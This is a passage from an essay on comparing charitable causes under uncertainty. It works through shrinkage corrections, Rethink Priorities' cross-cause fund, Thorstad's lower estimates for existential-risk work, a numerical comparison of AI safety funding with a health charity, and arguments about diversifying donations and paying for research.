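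Adjusting for earlier spending is hard even when people can count the results. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, estimated how many hens a dollar frees from cages. One source was a charity's report on its campaigns from 2015 to 2024. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross cause fund our first distribution round*, a researcher explains that the organisation cut the resulting figure by 70% because a dollar in 2026 probably achieves much less than the average dollar of that decade. The researcher calls the 70% a rough guess.

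### Published comparisons

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* introduces a series of reports from 2023 on whether a donor who maximizes expected value should put work on existential risks, such as human extinction, above everything else. In one report, Laura Duffy counts only the next three generations and assumes that the population and its quality of life stay about the same.

Duffy measures a project's effect in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, says researchers typically expect an effective project to remove 0.1 to 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars. The cost-per-life calculation in an earlier section used an assumed effect of 1 basis point per billion dollars.

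Duffy then allows for projects that do nothing or backfire. In one of her scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and that effect has a 55% chance of being good. If a backfire did as much harm as a success does good, the average effect would be 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 2% of the good a success does. Duffy assumes here that a backfire does less harm than a success does good, which makes the average higher.

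She compares the projects with the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets:

| Work on existential risk | Good done per dollar, compared with bed nets |
|---|---|
| Removes less than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars | Roughly equal |
| Removes many more basis points per billion dollars | 10 to 50 times as much |
| Most favourable assumptions, some of them very implausible | About 100 times as much |

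Counting later generations widens the range. Another of the reports, by Arvo Muñoz Morán, combines different assumptions about how fast the value of each period grows and how the risk of extinction changes. The future is worth 110 million times as much under one combination as under another. The higher value requires very fast growth and a risk that falls sharply once humanity gets through the present. Rethink Priorities concludes that work on existential risk has astronomical value only under a few of these combinations.

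Donors who look three generations ahead may disagree by a factor of about 100, and donors who count the whole future by a factor of about 100 million. If a donor's error is anywhere near that large, the adjusted value depends almost entirely on the prior.

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses an explicit model to divide donations among causes. The model compares GiveWell's fund for global health with Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which supports AI safety. It also includes funds for lead poisoning, farm animals, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The first round distributed more than $700,000 among these funds.

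For each fund, the researchers run thousands to millions of simulations of the good it does per dollar. They score the results under several worldviews, which differ in moral views and attitudes to risk. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, some worldviews have a "skeptical profile" that gives less weight to the most extreme results. One such profile counts the lowest 97.5% of the simulations in full and discounts the rest.

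Like shrinkage, this lowers the scores of funds whose value comes mostly from a few extreme results. But it doesn't use a prior for what funds usually achieve, so it can't correct a simulation whose typical result is too high. Rethink Priorities calls the threshold a judgement call and says a different one would have changed the results. It also says small changes in how much of the extinction risk comes from AI, rather than pandemics or nuclear war, can change where a significant part of the money goes.

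Rethink Priorities has taken grants from Longview and done paid research for GiveWell, so it has ties to both sides of the comparison. A commenter on its announcement worried that the research team leans towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks and has nobody who specialises in global health.

### Thorstad's lower estimates

Shrinkage corrects an existing estimate. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that many estimates for existential-risk work are too high even before shrinkage, because they exaggerate how much of the future a single success would save.

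*High risk, low reward*, one of his papers, begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, which counts this century and all the later ones that humanity can expect. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so:

value of the action = (f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

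Even eliminating this century's risk is worth at most one century of human life. The size of the risk cancels out, so cutting it from 20% to 10% does as much good as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Halving a high risk is more likely to save humanity this century than halving a low one, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards.

More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk, but much less if the risk stays high. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times the present century's value when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%. If instead every century has the same value, and an action cuts the risk by a tenth in all future centuries, the action is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value when the risk is 20%.

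The best way to avoid this result is to assume that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% per century afterwards, surviving this century is worth about 1,000 centuries. Cutting the present risk by a tenth is then worth 20 centuries, 200 times as much as in the first model. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall in risk is weak. Muñoz Morán's highest estimate of the future's value also relies on this assumption.

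In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from pandemics and biological weapons by 1%, and assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years with ten billion people. Thorstad adds other causes of extinction, which bring the total risk to 20% per century, and then assumes that the spending lowers the risk only in the present century.

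| Method of estimating the biological risk | Original cost per year of life | With other risks | With an effect only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 2 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 3 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities cost about $100 per year of life. On the original figures, the biological work costs less than that under the first and third methods and in part of the range under the second. After both changes, it costs more under all three. But if the total risk is 1% per century, it costs at most $50 under the first method even after both changes, which is still less than the charities cost.

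His third correction concerns the number of future people. Estimates often assume that the population will stay near the maximum the Earth could support. But birth rates are falling, and one projection he cites, based on 1.66 births per woman, puts the number of people still to be born at 20 to 30 billion. Bostrom had called 10¹⁶ future lives a conservative figure. Thorstad accepts that such projections are uncertain, and a recovery in birth rates would raise the total.

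His worked example concerns biology, but the same corrections apply to AI safety when a donor counts future generations. With 20 to 30 billion future people, the number of lives lost to extinction would be about four times today's population, instead of a million times. A donor who counts only people alive today, as in the earlier cost-per-life calculation, has no estimate of future population to correct.

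### Two causes in powers of ten

The following comparison uses invented figures on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a factor of ten. A top health charity has an estimate of 0, or a value of 1 per dollar, with an error of 0.3. AI safety has an estimate of +3, or 1,000 times as much, with an error of 1.5. Both estimates are medians, so if the donor ignores the prior, the true value is as likely to be above the estimate as below it.

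Both causes have the same prior, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The donor therefore expects a typical cause to do a tenth as much good as the health charity is estimated to do. The prior and the errors are normally distributed on this scale.

The first step is the usual shrinkage formula:

- For the health charity, w = 1 / (1 + 0.09) = 0.917. The adjusted figure is −1 + 0.917 × 1 = −0.083, a median value of 0.83.
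- For AI safety, w = 1 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.308. The adjusted figure is −1 + 0.308 × 4 = 0.231, a median value of 1.70.

The correction cuts AI safety's lead from a factor of 1,000 to about 2. That factor compares medians, but a donor who maximizes expected value needs the mean, which is higher than the median when uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. If a cause is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0.1, the midpoint on that scale is 1, but the average is 5.05. The possible gain above the midpoint is much larger than the possible loss below it, so more uncertainty around the same midpoint means a higher average.

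For a normal curve on this scale, the correction is:

logarithm of the mean = adjusted figure + (ln 10)/2 × remaining variance

The remaining variance is w times the error variance, and (ln 10)/2 is about 1.15. That gives:

- For the health charity, the remaining variance is 0.917 × 0.09 = 0.083. The logarithm of the mean is −0.083 + 1.15 × 0.083 = 0.012, so the adjusted expected value is about 1.0.
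- For AI safety, the remaining variance is 0.308 × 2.25 = 0.692. The logarithm of the mean is 0.231 + 1.15 × 0.692 = 1.028, so the adjusted expected value is about 10.7.

AI safety's value is now ten times the health charity's. Most of that lead comes from the second step, which multiplies AI safety's value by more than six and the health charity's by only 1.2.

With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, very good causes are rarer. The shrinkage weights fall to 0.735 for the health charity and 0.1 for AI safety, and the same steps give expected values of about 0.65 and 0.46. The health charity comes first, even though the estimates and their errors have not changed.

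| Prior standard deviation | Health charity | AI safety | Raw AI estimate needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 33,000 times the health charity's |
| 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 2.1 | 15 times |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.7 | Half |

The two causes tie when the standard deviation is about 0.59, which means the middle 95% of causes span about 2.3 orders of magnitude. The health data in an earlier section suggested a span of two to three orders of magnitude for health programmes alone. If causes differ more from one another than health programmes do, AI safety probably comes first in this example.

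But the last row of the table should make a donor suspicious. With a prior standard deviation of 1, AI safety would tie with the health charity even if its raw estimate were half as high. A cause with no estimate would have an expected value of 1.4 under this prior, more than the health charity's 1.0, so the donor would be favouring causes simply because nobody knows much about them.

This happens because a few very large possible values dominate the mean. For AI safety, the top 2.5% of possible values account for 48% of the expected value, compared with about 10% for the health charity. If a donor counted those values as zero, a harsher rule than the one Rethink Priorities describes, AI safety's lead would fall from tenfold to about sixfold. A donor who doubts that any project could be worth thousands of times as much as the best health charity should use a prior with a thinner upper tail.

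AI safety's lead also depends on whether the estimates are medians or averages. Many published estimates are averages over simulations or scenarios, so they already include the boost from uncertainty, and a donor who treats them as medians counts that uncertainty twice. If +3 and 0 were such averages, the donor would first have to convert them into medians, and the extra term would cancel exactly. The adjusted expected values would then be 1.70 and 0.83, the same as the medians in the first step. AI safety would lead by a factor of only 2, and the tie would move to a prior standard deviation of 0.79.

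Thorstad's corrections would lower the raw estimate for AI safety. If they cut it from +3 to +2, the adjusted value would fall only from 10.7 to 5.3 under the wide prior, because shrinkage removes most of the difference between the two raw estimates. Under the narrow prior it would fall from 0.46 to 0.36. The order of the causes would stay the same under both priors.

### Spreading money over causes

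If small changes in the prior can reverse the order, it may seem safer to fund both causes. In June 2026, commenters on titotal's post argued about whether the optimizer's curse justifies doing so. David T thought the main lesson of the curse was that a funder or a movement shouldn't put the vast majority of its effort into one cause. simon liked the idea but didn't think it followed, and asked which assumptions would be enough to prove it.

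*Philanthropic diversification*, on the EA Forum, gives the usual argument for donating to a single recipient. If a donor's first dollar does the most good at one charity, the second dollar probably does too, and so on until the money runs out. Uncertainty doesn't change this for a risk-neutral donor. In the example with the wide prior, moving a dollar from AI safety to health lowers that dollar's expected good from 10.7 to 1.0.

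One commenter replied that a funder who backs only the threat with the highest estimate has probably picked the one with the largest error and neglected the threat that is really the most dangerous. That may well be true, but if the estimates are equally prone to error, every other threat is even less likely to be the most dangerous one, so moving money to it does less good on average. If some estimates are more prone to error than others, the remedy is to adjust them and fund whichever cause then comes first.

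Diminishing returns, which MaxReith gave as a reason to spread people over several threats, are also a good reason to spread money. Suppose a single large funder pays for both causes, and doubling the money a cause has received halves the value of the next dollar. The funder then does best by dividing the money in proportion to the adjusted values. AI safety gets 91% with the wide prior and 41% with the narrow one, and health gets the rest. The funder doesn't have to be sure which cause comes first, because a modest change in the estimates leads to a modest change in the split.

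As simon pointed out, this matters for a movement but hardly for an individual. Someone with $1,000 can't noticeably lower the value of the next dollar in either cause. If large funders have already divided their money well, the next dollar does equal good in both, and the individual can give to either. If the funders have given too little to one cause, the individual should give everything to that one.

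Risk aversion is another possible reason. A donor may care about the chance of achieving something, and giving to malaria nets as well as AI safety makes it less likely that the whole sum is wasted. simon also suggested that disappointing results could discourage future donations. But Rethink Priorities distinguishes several kinds of risk aversion, and they don't all favour health. Wanting mainly to avoid the worst outcomes strengthens the case for funding work against extinction, while a dislike of making no difference, or of relying on poorly known probabilities, weakens it.

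simon's most original argument concerned manipulation. If people know that a donor gives everything to the cause with the highest estimate, they have a reason to supply inflated figures. A donor who spreads money over several good options makes such figures less profitable. Another commenter agreed that winner-takes-all funding encourages people to game the numbers, while a third asked who would do this and what they would gain. simon admitted that he hadn't worked the idea out and couldn't say how much spreading it would justify.

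Moral disagreement also leads Rethink Priorities to spread its money. Its researchers think that backing a single cause requires too much confidence in one set of moral views, one attitude to risk and one account of what the money achieves. Their model allocates money in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's value as the fund receives more, so diminishing returns also favor spreading. Even a donor who is certain about the moral questions would still have diminishing returns as a reason to spread money.

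### Paying for better estimates

A donor can also fund research into which cause is better. Jack_S argued in the same discussion that this is especially valuable for an uncertain cause that looks exceptionally promising, because good research could persuade many others to take up the cause or drop it.

The two-cause example shows how much such research could be worth. With the narrow prior, the donor would fund health and get 0.65 per dollar. Suppose a study could reveal AI safety's true value first. There is a 19% chance that the study would put AI safety ahead, and the donor would then switch. On average, the donor would get 0.79 per dollar, so it would be worth spending up to 18% of the budget on the study. An imperfect study is worth less:

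| Error of the new study (orders of magnitude) | Most the donor should pay, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 2% |

These figures assume that the study's errors are independent of those in the first estimate. If the study repeats the first estimate's mistakes, it is worth less. But other donors can use the results too. If the findings would guide $1 billion of donations, a study worth 2% of that amount would justify spending up to $20 million.

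More uncertainty doesn't always make research worth a larger share of the money. With the wide prior, there is about a 40% chance that a perfect study would put the health charity ahead. But the donor would then gain at most 1.0 per dollar by switching, compared with the 10.7 already expected from AI safety, so even a perfect study is worth only about 2% of the budget. Research tends to be worth a larger share when the adjusted values are close.

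Research may not reduce the error enough to help. titotal thinks that researchers have only brought the uncertainty in estimates of existential risk down from "ridiculously" large to "extremely" large, and that this isn't enough. In his simulation, lowering the error from three orders of magnitude to two hardly helped the evaluator find a more dangerous threat, but lowering it from two to one led the evaluator to a threat whose true danger was about ten times as great. A research programme could therefore make progress for years before it improved anyone's choice of cause.

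Some parts of the estimate are easier to study than others. Researchers can add up what funders have already spent on AI safety and test whether a safety method works on today's systems, but they couldn't learn from either how likely extinction is. In this section's opening example, removing the errors for tractability and earlier spending would lower the total error from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 1. If the estimate stayed at +3, AI safety's adjusted value would rise from 0.46 to 1.07 under the narrow prior, putting it ahead of the health charity. A donor who holds that prior should expect the research to lower the estimate as well, but can't know by how much without paying for it.
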